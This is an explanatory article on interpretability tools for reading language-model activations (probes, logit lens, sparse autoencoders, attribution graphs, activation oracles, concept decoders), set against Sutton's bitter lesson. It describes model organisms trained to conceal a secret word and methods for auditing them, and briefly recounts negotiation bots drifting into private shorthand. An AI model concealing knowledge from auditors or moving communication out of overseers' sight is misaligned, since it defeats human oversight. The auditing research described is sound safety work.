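# The bitter-lesson argument for learned natural-language decoders of activations

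## Two ways to read a language model's activations

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token in the text so far, the network looks up a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a medium-sized model. The top of the stack produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

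Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens it to a shared memory, since each layer adds its contribution without overwriting what earlier layers put there. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information between positions, so that in a sentence about Michael Jordan the word "plays" can receive information from "Jordan". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately and adds new information to it. To get an activation, a researcher stops the network after some layer and copies the vector at one token. In a model with nine billion parameters, this vector contains several thousand numbers. There is one activation for every token at every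 layer, so a 200-token reply from a 40-layer model produces 8,000 of them.

Those numbers are easy to print, but a reader learns almost nothing from them because a single number seldom stands for a single thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes some interference between concepts, which does little harm as long as few of them are present at once.

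In a toy model of this, each entry of a long vector x is the strength of one concept, and most entries are zero. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which removes some of the interference between concepts. Under the right conditions, the network represents more concepts in h than h has entries. Someone inspecting h then sees only sums of overlapping directions, with no list of what the directions mean.

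### A model with a secret word

The tools for recovering that list are easiest to compare on a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour so that they can test auditing methods on it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes twenty of them, made from Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained to play a version of the board game Taboo. Each model gives hints about one secret word but never states it or confirms a correct guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training conversations, and the researchers checked that the secret word appeared in none of them, so each Taboo model had to work out its word from the hints. The words include "smile" and "moon", and the "moon" model introduces itself as "a solitary traveler in the night sky".

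### Purpose-built tools

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that detects one property in activations. Researchers collect activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that each activation h gets a score, w·h + b, that is high for the first group and low for the second. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers inserted into the network, and add that finding information there does not show how the model uses it, so the person using the probe still has to find out whether the property matters to the model's behaviour. That person also has to choose which property to test. Someone who already suspected "smile" could train a probe on ordinary sentences about smiling and watch whether the score rises while the Taboo model gives its hints. Someone with no suspicion would need a probe for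 every candidate, and the researchers drew their secret words from a list of 1,000 common nouns.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no hypothesis and no training. A language model's last step multiplies the final residual-stream vector by a matrix that converts it into logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a ranking of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the "smile" model, the probability of "smile" peaks around layers 30 to 37 while the model writes a hint that does not contain the word. The peaks tend to fall on unremarkable tokens such as a comma, "a" or "the". To turn these probabilities into a guess, Cywiński and colleagues had to choose a layer (32), average the probabilities over the whole reply, and exclude every word the model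 had used. The secret then ranked first in 16.5% of attempts and in the top five in 35%. Because the method returns only single tokens, it suits a one-word secret much better than it would suit a hidden goal.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here the d's are the dictionary directions, usually many more than h has entries. The f's are the strengths of the corresponding features, and nearly all of them are zero for any given activation. Training minimises

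‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of active features. SAEs are attractive because researchers don't have to specify which concepts to look for, so an SAE can find concepts that no researcher thought to ask about.

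The features it finds, though, are numbered and have no names. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, lists the usual ways of naming one. A researcher can read the passages that excite the feature most, look up the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to its direction, or have a language model write a description. On the "smile" model, a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 32 shows the feature for "smile", number 9936, strongly active across many tokens of the hint. Two features seemed to stand for "dance". Across all twenty models, the right feature was the strongest in 12% of attempts and among the top five in 35%. The researchers knew the secret words and had matched features to them by hand in advance, so these figures measure how often the right feature stood out. An auditor who did not know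 the word would still have had to recognise the right feature among the others.

All three tools give information about what an activation contains. Circuit analysis traces which internal components cause a given output and how they interact. Its best-known recent form is the attribution graph, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds for one prompt at a time. The method first replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, networks that resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing an activation. It then freezes the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. With those frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is the source feature's strength times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the effects arriving at it. The graph has a node for each active feature, input token and candidate output,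 along with nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Its edges are the direct effects between nodes.

A raw graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but it still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A person then labels the features, groups related ones into "supernodes", and tests the resulting explanation by suppressing a group in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph implies. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the explanation includes an intermediate step in which features for Texas, which is not named in the prompt, lead to Austin.

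We can only infer what such a graph would contain for a Taboo model. Features for the game and for smiling would probably contribute to the words of the hint, while something else would make the token "smile" less likely. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares models' logits before and after fine-tuning, describes the training as causing the model to actively suppress its word. In the follow-up by Cywiński and colleagues, adding a request for the secret in another language to their other attacks noticeably raised the success rate, which also suggests suppression. None of the other purpose-built tools would show that suppression as a mechanism. Because the graph freezes attention, however, it would show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

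The usual complaint about circuits is that they take too much human labour. When Anthropic presented this work in March 2025, it said that the method took a few hours of effort for prompts of only tens of words and captured a fraction of the model's total computation. Ameisen and colleagues had tried to group features automatically but found no method good enough for all the groupings they needed. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. But this step is getting cheaper. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives the feature descriptions to a small commercial model, GPT-5 mini, which groups the features for about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. This method recovered the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. However, the test used a model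 with only two billion parameters, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

### A language model as the reader

The other way to read an activation is to use a natural-language decoder, a language model that takes activations as input and produces text about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make an oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the target model, the model under study, on questions about activations with known answers. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question in plain English, and the researchers add the target model's activations at the placeholder positions. To find a Taboo model's secret word, they take the activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply and ask the oracle for the word. In their illustration, the oracle correctly answers "tree", although its training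 data included no activations from Taboo models.

With a natural-language decoder, a person chooses the activations, writes the question, and decides whether to believe the answer. They don't have to read a layer-by-layer table or name a list of features.

That last step is harder than it sounds, because a decoder can make inferences that the model did not. In its account of activation oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations represent several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might infer this from those facts and report it as something the model had represented. A probe or an SAE is less capable of such inferences, so it is less likely to add them.

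Some decoders don't need a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. For a Taboo model whose secret word is "smile", the description would ideally mention both the guessing game and the word.

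The Taboo results so far are not a fair basis for ranking these methods. In the first study, a separate language model that read only the hints guessed the word in 54.5% of attempts, more often than either the logit lens or the SAE. The tools' scores on the first twenty models are also probably inflated, because those models appear to have been trained without unrelated chat data. According to the follow-up, such training biases a Taboo model's activations towards the secret, which makes tools that read activations look unrealistically good.

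Karvonen and colleagues used Taboo models with 90% general chat mixed into the training data. Their prompts asked for the secret word outright, and a model can refuse such a request without giving any hints. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best purpose-built interpretability tool. The 4% comes from the follow-up study, where a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, read the tool's output and made a single guess, so the score depends on both the tool and Gemma. Any method is likely to score low on this test, because a model can refuse without using its secret word, and its activations may then contain no trace of it.

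Probes, SAEs and transcoders learn from data, as decoders do, but their designers fix the form of the answer in advance (a score, a sparse list, a graph), and someone has to translate it into a claim about the model. A decoder answers in ordinary language, and how good its answer is depends largely on training. This is why Anthropic calls activation oracles "bitter lesson-compliant", after Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit growing computation tend to overtake methods built on human insight. More compute also helps the purpose-built tools. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders were better substitutes for the MLPs they replaced, and the largest one for their 18-layer test model reproduced the model's next token on half of the test prompts. Patel and colleagues use a language model to do work that used to take a researcher an hour or two. The two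 approaches should both improve as compute grows, but which will improve faster is an open question.

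## Sutton's bitter lesson and the cases behind it

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on the previous 70 years of AI research. He concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He called the lesson bitter because these methods kept outperforming the approach researchers preferred, which was to build their own understanding of a problem into the program.

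### Why built-in knowledge stops paying

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He writes that most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But it stays roughly fixed only for about as long as a typical research project. If the price halves every two years, a dollar buys twice as much computation at the end of a two-year project as at the start, and a clever piece of chess knowledge might easily improve a program more than that doubling does. After twenty years, a dollar buys about a thousand times as much computation, and few pieces of knowledge improve a program as much as that increase does.

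Only methods that can use extra computation benefit from it. Sutton names two families of methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. Search examines possible courses of action and compares where they lead. Learning adjusts a program's parameters to fit data or experience. With more computation, a program can search further or learn from more examples without anyone supplying a new idea about the problem.

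Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but he argues that it gets in the way later. Researchers who spend time on it have less time for methods that scale, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. The knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to apply general methods to it. Sutton is describing how research usually goes, since he says that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other" and only tend to in practice.

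Sutton goes further at the end of the essay, arguing that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so programmers should stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or symmetries and build in only the methods that can discover such things. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Sutton's historical cases can support at most the soft reading.

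### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It had 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. It used alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through moves and replies and skips any line that cannot change the choice of move. Sutton recalls that its success dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to capture how people understand the game. They said that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people played chess.

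Deep Blue is a less pure example than the essay suggests. Its designers wanted the chips to include every evaluation term found in chess books, so the machine judged positions by rules that people had written. The match showed how much a huge search could add to human chess knowledge, without showing that the knowledge was useless. The leading engines kept combining search with handwritten evaluation rules for another twenty years. Stockfish, a computer chess world champion in 2016, scored a position as a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

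This recipe worked less well for Go. The game is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. Programs that combined search with handcrafted features had reached only a strong amateur level when DeepMind built AlphaGo. One of AlphaGo's neural networks learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to predict who would win. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1.

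The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it started from random play and learned by playing against itself. For each position, the network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search guided by those outputs then runs 1,600 simulations and usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the game's actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

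After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 of Google's TPU chips while the older version used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. The fairest comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and architecture but started from human games and had handcrafted features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and the larger AlphaGo Zero network beat Master 89–11.

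Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture only to imitate human players. It picked the expert's move 60.4% of the time, better than any earlier system, and predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught network did. The self-taught player still beat it within its first day of training. Imitating experts was an easy and sensible training target, but it produced a weaker player than self-play did.

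AlphaZero brought the method back to chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced the handcrafted features with a network that takes a position and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, the expected result. Training minimises

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and π holds the move probabilities that the search produced. The first term penalises bad predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The last keeps the network's weights, θ, small. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess, and the researchers used the same one for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

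AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and its strength increased faster than Stockfish's when both had more time per move. But those four hours of training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network, and in the match AlphaZero ran on 4 TPUs while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. The result shows that a method with no chess knowledge beyond the rules could turn a large amount of computation into better play than decades of expert refinement had produced, though it doesn't compare the two methods using equal computation.

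A smaller result from Go supports a similar lesson. AlphaGo Zero's designers used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. AlphaZero was also built to play chess, which lacks this symmetry, so it did not use it. It still won 60 of 100 Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the method was general but each network was specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar distinction, accepting that domain knowledge becomes less useful as computation grows but arguing that specialising in a domain remains worthwhile.

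### Speech, vision and translation

Sutton's speech recognition example is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the units of sound that distinguish words) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each with its own probabilities of producing particular sounds. These models did much more computation and, in Sutton's account, won. Over the following decades, statistics came to dominate language processing. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation, along with very large training sets. Researchers usually measure progress in speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Sutton gives no scores for either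 change, which makes this the least exact of his cases.

The change in vision was more abrupt. Early researchers treated seeing as a search for edges or simple solid shapes. Later ones used features such as SIFT, a hand-designed method from 1999 that finds distinctive points in an image and describes the pattern of light and dark around each. The decisive contest was the 2012 ImageNet challenge, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and were scored on how often the correct label was missing from their five best guesses. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, is sceptical about how far the approach can go, but he names this network's paper among those that reignited the field.

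Machine translation followed the same course, though Sutton doesn't list it. For decades engineers wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began estimating translation probabilities from large collections of translated text, and neural networks replaced the statistical systems in the mid-2010s. When Google switched in 2016, it reported that the neural system made 60% fewer errors on simple sentences than the statistical one, according to human judges. Today's language models also translate, and as *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) points out, they use none of the syntactic parsers or logical forms that dominated much of late-twentieth-century AI.

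Translation also has no measure of success as clear as checkmate. Developers have long used BLEU, a score from 2002 that counts the short runs of words a translation shares with human reference translations. BLEU is easy to compute, but it can give a good translation a low score because its wording differs from the references. This is one reason Google asked people to judge translations.

### Brooks's reply and the value of structure

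The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to places where Sutton wasn't counting it. People design a network's architecture and training procedure, and label its training examples. They designed the convolutional network, the type that won in 2012, to apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. Brooks thought that making the network learn this would multiply the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

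The Go experiments support Sutton surprisingly well. With the training data held fixed, switching to a newer type of network made the player stronger by over 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Combining AlphaGo's two networks into one added around 600 more. Both were human design choices, but the newer type of network came from image recognition, and inventing it required no knowledge of Go. That is perhaps the best answer to Brooks. Sutton already allows for convolution and certain invariances in his account of vision, and he wants to exclude knowledge of what the program is supposed to find out.

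The line between the two isn't always easy to draw. A reader who commented on Brooks's essay suggested that the trick is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but no correct ones, and added that how to do this is not at all obvious. Convolution comes close, though it may matter less as data grows. The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, has much less image-specific structure than convolutional networks. It did worse than they did with modest amounts of training data and better with very large amounts.

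Some examples from science fit Sutton's argument less well. Nielsen, a physicist who keeps public notes on AI, quotes the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of simulating the forces between particles. Cranmer says some problems in the field are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers enforce the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and credited rapid progress in several fields, including protein folding, to combining domain knowledge with machine learning. He thought the bitter lesson applied more where such knowledge is weak.

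AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known example. It won the field's main blind test in 2020 by a wide margin. Its designers gave it the sequences of related proteins and built in geometric constraints, including a component whose results don't depend on which way the protein is facing. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, dropped that component in 2024 and learned from randomly rotated examples instead. Sutton may therefore still be right about this case in the long run, but for several years the structured system was the better choice for biologists.

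Brooks also complained that training took so much data, money and electricity that only very large companies could afford it. He cited reports that the growth of computing power on a single chip was slowing sharply, which matters because Sutton's explanation depends on computation getting cheaper. A company can also get more computation by spending more, and the general method may still win that way, but Brooks is right that the comparison should include the added expense.

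### Whether Sutton chose his cases after the fact

Sutton presents four successes but doesn't list the attempts he chose them from, so readers can't tell how often a general method failed to overtake an engineered one, or how long a researcher should wait before concluding that it won't. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) objects that the history of AI is too short to support the lesson, and that the real bitter lesson is that we can't predict what will work. Even *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On*, which collects further examples in Sutton's favour, says the lesson is clear only in hindsight.

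A narrower version of the complaint is that the cases are too similar. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) observes that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended, while common sense is open-ended. This objection identified a place where the lesson might fail. Since then, language models have become useful for a wide range of open-ended tasks without a hand-built store of common-sense facts. Their success is some evidence for the lesson, and it came after Sutton's essay. Sutton himself says that he did not expect neural networks to be so effective at language. Whether their success supports his own view depends on whether language models are an example of what he meant.

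### Sutton on language models

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel said that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether the models are a case of the lesson at all. They use massive computation and improve with more of it until they run out of internet text, but they also put in lots of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he said would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

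Sutton's main objection is that a language model has no goal and therefore no standard of a right answer. A chess program gets feedback on whether it won, while a model that imitates text gets feedback on what a person wrote, which in Sutton's view is not the same as what is true or what would happen. Patel replied that predicting the next token is a goal, and that companies now also train models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Sutton rejected the first point because the predictions don't affect what comes next. He partly accepted the second, agreeing that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought learning how the physical world behaves was very different.

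Patel also asked why researchers couldn't start from a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton answered that they could in principle, but that this has always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. The history of Go supports him only in part. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, and the stronger AlphaGo Master both started from human games. Learning from scratch produced a better player than either, but it relied on a simulator that could score millions of games with very little computation. It is unclear what could score most of the tasks people use language models for.

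Sutton described the lesson as an empirical observation about 70 years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". Anyone who applies it to a new field therefore needs some reason to think the new field resembles the old ones.

### What the successes had in common

Sutton does not say when the lesson applies. The four conditions below are a reconstruction based on the cases and his critics' comments on them, and no one has tested the conditions as a set.

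1. Performance kept rising with more computation and data. AlphaGo Zero improved when its designers extended training from 3 days to 40 and doubled the depth of the network, and self-play meant that it never ran out of games. Vision and speech needed large collections of labelled examples, which somebody had to make. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that many things resist being turned into data, and that the lesson cannot take hold without enough of it.

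2. The training score was the goal, or close to it, and was cheap to compute. A program can apply the rules of Go to a finished game and know who won. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), another early reply to Sutton, notes that researchers in vision and speech directly measure the ability they want. It contrasts this with an experiment at Facebook in which bots learned to negotiate over a set of items. The researchers hoped that the bots would learn to communicate in coherent English, but the score rewarded only the deal, and the bots drifted into a private shorthand that worked just as well. More computation would have made them better negotiators without bringing back the English. The Go network that imitated experts is a milder example, since it excelled at its training task and lost to a player that had trained on winning.

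3. The losing method relied on human knowledge that did not grow with computation. A faster computer let Stockfish look further ahead, but it did not give Stockfish a new idea about king safety. People had to supply that, at the speed at which people work. If the older method can also turn computation into knowledge, there is less reason to expect it to level off.

4. Users wanted the result and did not need an account of how the system reached it. Chess is the revealing case here, because many researchers had wanted the account. *The Wrong Classroom* suggests that they chose chess as a test in the belief that a machine would have to play like a human to win. Deep Blue won without doing so, and they learned little about human thought from it. By the score that everyone had agreed on, this didn't matter. Nor does it matter to someone dictating a message how the phone recognises the words,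 whereas for researchers who study activations the account is the product.

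## How natural-language decoders are trained

Researchers have no collection of activations paired with correct descriptions, comparable to the transcribed recordings used to train speech recognisers. They can't write the descriptions themselves because reading activations is the problem they are trying to solve, so they have to get the right answers from another source. Activation oracles learn mainly from facts about the text the target model was processing. Predictive concept decoders learn by predicting what comes next, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn by rebuilding the activation. The source of the answers determines how much training data researchers can produce without human labour and influences what a decoder learns to report.

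### Activation oracles

Ordinary language models can describe activations to some extent. Patchscopes (2024) inserts an activation into an unmodified copy of the target model and has the copy interpret it. Training a model on examples with known answers works much better. Activation oracles take their approach from *LatentQA* (2024), in which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt described the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in plain language.

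The researchers give the target model an instruction, record its activations during the conversation, and ask the decoder how the instruction affects the model. They know the answer because they know the instruction. In one training example, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, the user first tells the model to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, then asks whether it has any thought-provoking idea to discuss. The decoder is asked how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

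Some of these examples give the decoder activations only from tokens after the instruction. Those tokens don't contain the instruction, so the decoder has to use whatever information about it the target model's attention has copied forward. Recovering that information is closer to reading the model's state than recovering the tokens themselves would be.

Karvonen and colleagues kept this task and added two others, for a total of about a million examples.

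| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before this? | The text itself |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction in the prompt |

A system prompt is an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, that a developer places before a conversation. The 64,000 system-prompt examples come from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's dataset of synthetic conversations. Half keep the original format, with activations from every token of the chosen part of the conversation. The other half use only one to three tokens near the end, so the oracle has far fewer activations to work from.

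The classification data covers true and false statements, factual relations, sentiment, gender, logical inference, named entities and verb tense, with 48,000 examples of each. Two-thirds of these examples use a single activation from one of the last few tokens. The researchers varied the position because an oracle always trained on the same position became brittle. One reason they preferred single activations is that an oracle given activations from the whole passage can often recover the text of a film review and classify its sentiment from that text. This is called text inversion, and it is scored the same as reading the target model's own judgement of the review.

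To make the examples of nearby text, the researchers run the target model on a passage from the web or a chat log and take activations from one token or several in a row. The oracle must then write the tokens that came just before or just after. The number of tokens it writes varies at random, up to 20 according to the paper's main text and up to 50 according to its appendix. These tokens never overlap with the ones that supplied the activations, so the oracle can't succeed by naming the tokens at those positions. The task needs no labels, and any collection of text can supply more examples.

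Besides the placeholders and the question, an oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues use a question mark as the placeholder, so a prompt about three activations from a film review might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle processes it normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder position i, the researchers then add the activation vᵢ to the oracle's own residual-stream vector hᵢ:

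h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Dividing vᵢ by its length ‖vᵢ‖ and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ keeps its direction but gives it the same length as hᵢ, the vector already at the placeholder. If hᵢ has length 10 and vᵢ has length 200, the formula shrinks vᵢ to length 10 before adding it to hᵢ. The later layers then process the sum like any other vector, and attention carries information from the placeholders to the positions where the oracle writes its answer. Because the formula sets the length, the same oracle can take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without recalibration.

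The addition happens after layer 1, the second layer counting from zero. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt had instead replaced the vector at the placeholder, after layer 0. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, training made the placeholder vectors arriving at the injection point grow by a factor of 20 at layer 0 and 100,000 at layer 1. Adding a vector of matched length solved this. The choice of layer mattered less. On Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model they used, layer 0 gave results 1 to 11% worse than layer 1, while for two smaller models the choice made no significant difference to the training loss.

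The training itself is ordinary supervised learning. For an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, … the oracle minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | activations, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which means that it learns to give each token of the known answer a high probability. For the open models, the researchers leave the original weights alone and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. With the adapter off, the network is the target model and produces activations. With the adapter on, it is the oracle and answers questions about them. The researchers therefore don't have to store activations in advance.

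The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was trained a little differently. Training updated all of its weights, replaced the vector at layer 0, used activations from a single middle layer, and had the oracle predict only earlier text. So "activation oracle" refers more to a group of related training methods than to one fixed design.

In the standard recipe, 60% of the examples need no labels. The classification examples come from datasets that people had already collected and labelled, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative. Adding another property would require another labelled dataset, though a language model could now produce many of the labels. The examples also don't teach an oracle to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues observe that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

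### Predictive concept decoders

An activation oracle receives the whole activation and can use all of a language model's abilities to interpret it, but it is hard to tell which part of the activation an answer came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) puts a bottleneck between the activation and the answer. An encoder reduces the activation to a short list of concepts, and a second language model, called the answering model here, gets only that list and a question.

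The encoder is much simpler than a language model. Given an activation a, it computes

c = TopK(Wa + b)

Each row of the matrix W is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept, so Wa + b measures how strongly the activation expresses each concept. TopK keeps the k highest values and sets the rest to zero. Another matrix converts the result back into a vector of the original size, which the answering model receives in place of a token. Huang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the target model. Each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers, the dictionary has 32,768 concepts, and the encoder keeps 16 of them for each token.

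The encoder resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns directions that are good for rebuilding the activation. But this encoder trains together with the answering model, so it learns directions that help that model make correct predictions. When Huang and colleagues replaced these directions with those from their best SAE and trained only the answering model, the system did poorly on questions about what the target model assumed about a user.

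Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, the bottleneck forces it to find concepts that are useful for many questions. The short list of concepts also lets a person check an answer by looking up automatically written descriptions of the concepts behind it.

In one of their cases, the target model refuses a harmful request. Such a model's usual explanation is the user's safety, but the answering model's explanation is legal liability. The list shows that concepts related to liability were active, so the answering model's explanation had some basis in the activation. This does not establish that liability influenced the refusal, and Huang and colleagues call this use of the system speculative.

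In a more awkward example, the system prompt implies that the user is male. The relevant concepts in the activations of the user's message have descriptions such as "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". A person who sees that an answer of "male" is based on a concept for a man's name can decide how far to trust it. An oracle would give the answer without that evidence.

The bottleneck can pass on more information than a list of 16 concepts suggests. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, so the choice alone can carry 196 bits for each token. Identifying one token in the target model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. In principle, one list could therefore identify 11 tokens of the text, although a simple encoder like this one is unlikely to encode information that efficiently. The answering model can also still draw its own conclusions from the concepts, as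 an oracle can from an activation, but the bottleneck provides a record of which concepts the model received.

Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive segments of 16 tokens each. The target model reads the first two, and the encoder converts the activations from the middle segment into concepts. The answering model then predicts each token of the third segment from those concepts and the segment's earlier tokens. The loss has the same form as an oracle's, with the third segment as the answer. The answering model gets nothing directly from the first segment, but the target model's attention has mixed some information about it into the middle activations.

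In this stage, the answering model learns to predict the text that somebody actually wrote, rather than what the target model would have produced. Huang and colleagues also tried training it to match the target model's own predictions, which gave similar but slightly worse results. The two signals are close because a language model's training makes its predictions resemble real text, but they differ where the target model predicts badly. Training on real text still rewards the answering model for getting the continuation right in those cases, so this stage doesn't strictly train it to predict the target model's behaviour.

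In a training run of 72 million tokens, the encoder stopped selecting nearly a third of the concepts. A concept that the encoder never selects gets no training signal from the predictions, so the researchers added a second loss term. It takes the unused concepts whose directions are closest to the current activation and moves them closer. This kept more than 90% of the concepts in use.

Training first uses observed behaviour in the second stage, which teaches the system to answer questions. This stage uses SynthSys, a dataset of conversations in which the target model has made some assumption about the user, such as the user's job or marital status. The dataset includes only conversations where the target model's answers to several questions about the conversation agreed with the assumption. In a typical item, the system prompt states that the user is a woman, and the user asks for help with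 brain fog. The answering model receives concepts from the user's message alone and has to choose what the target model assumes about the user's gender.

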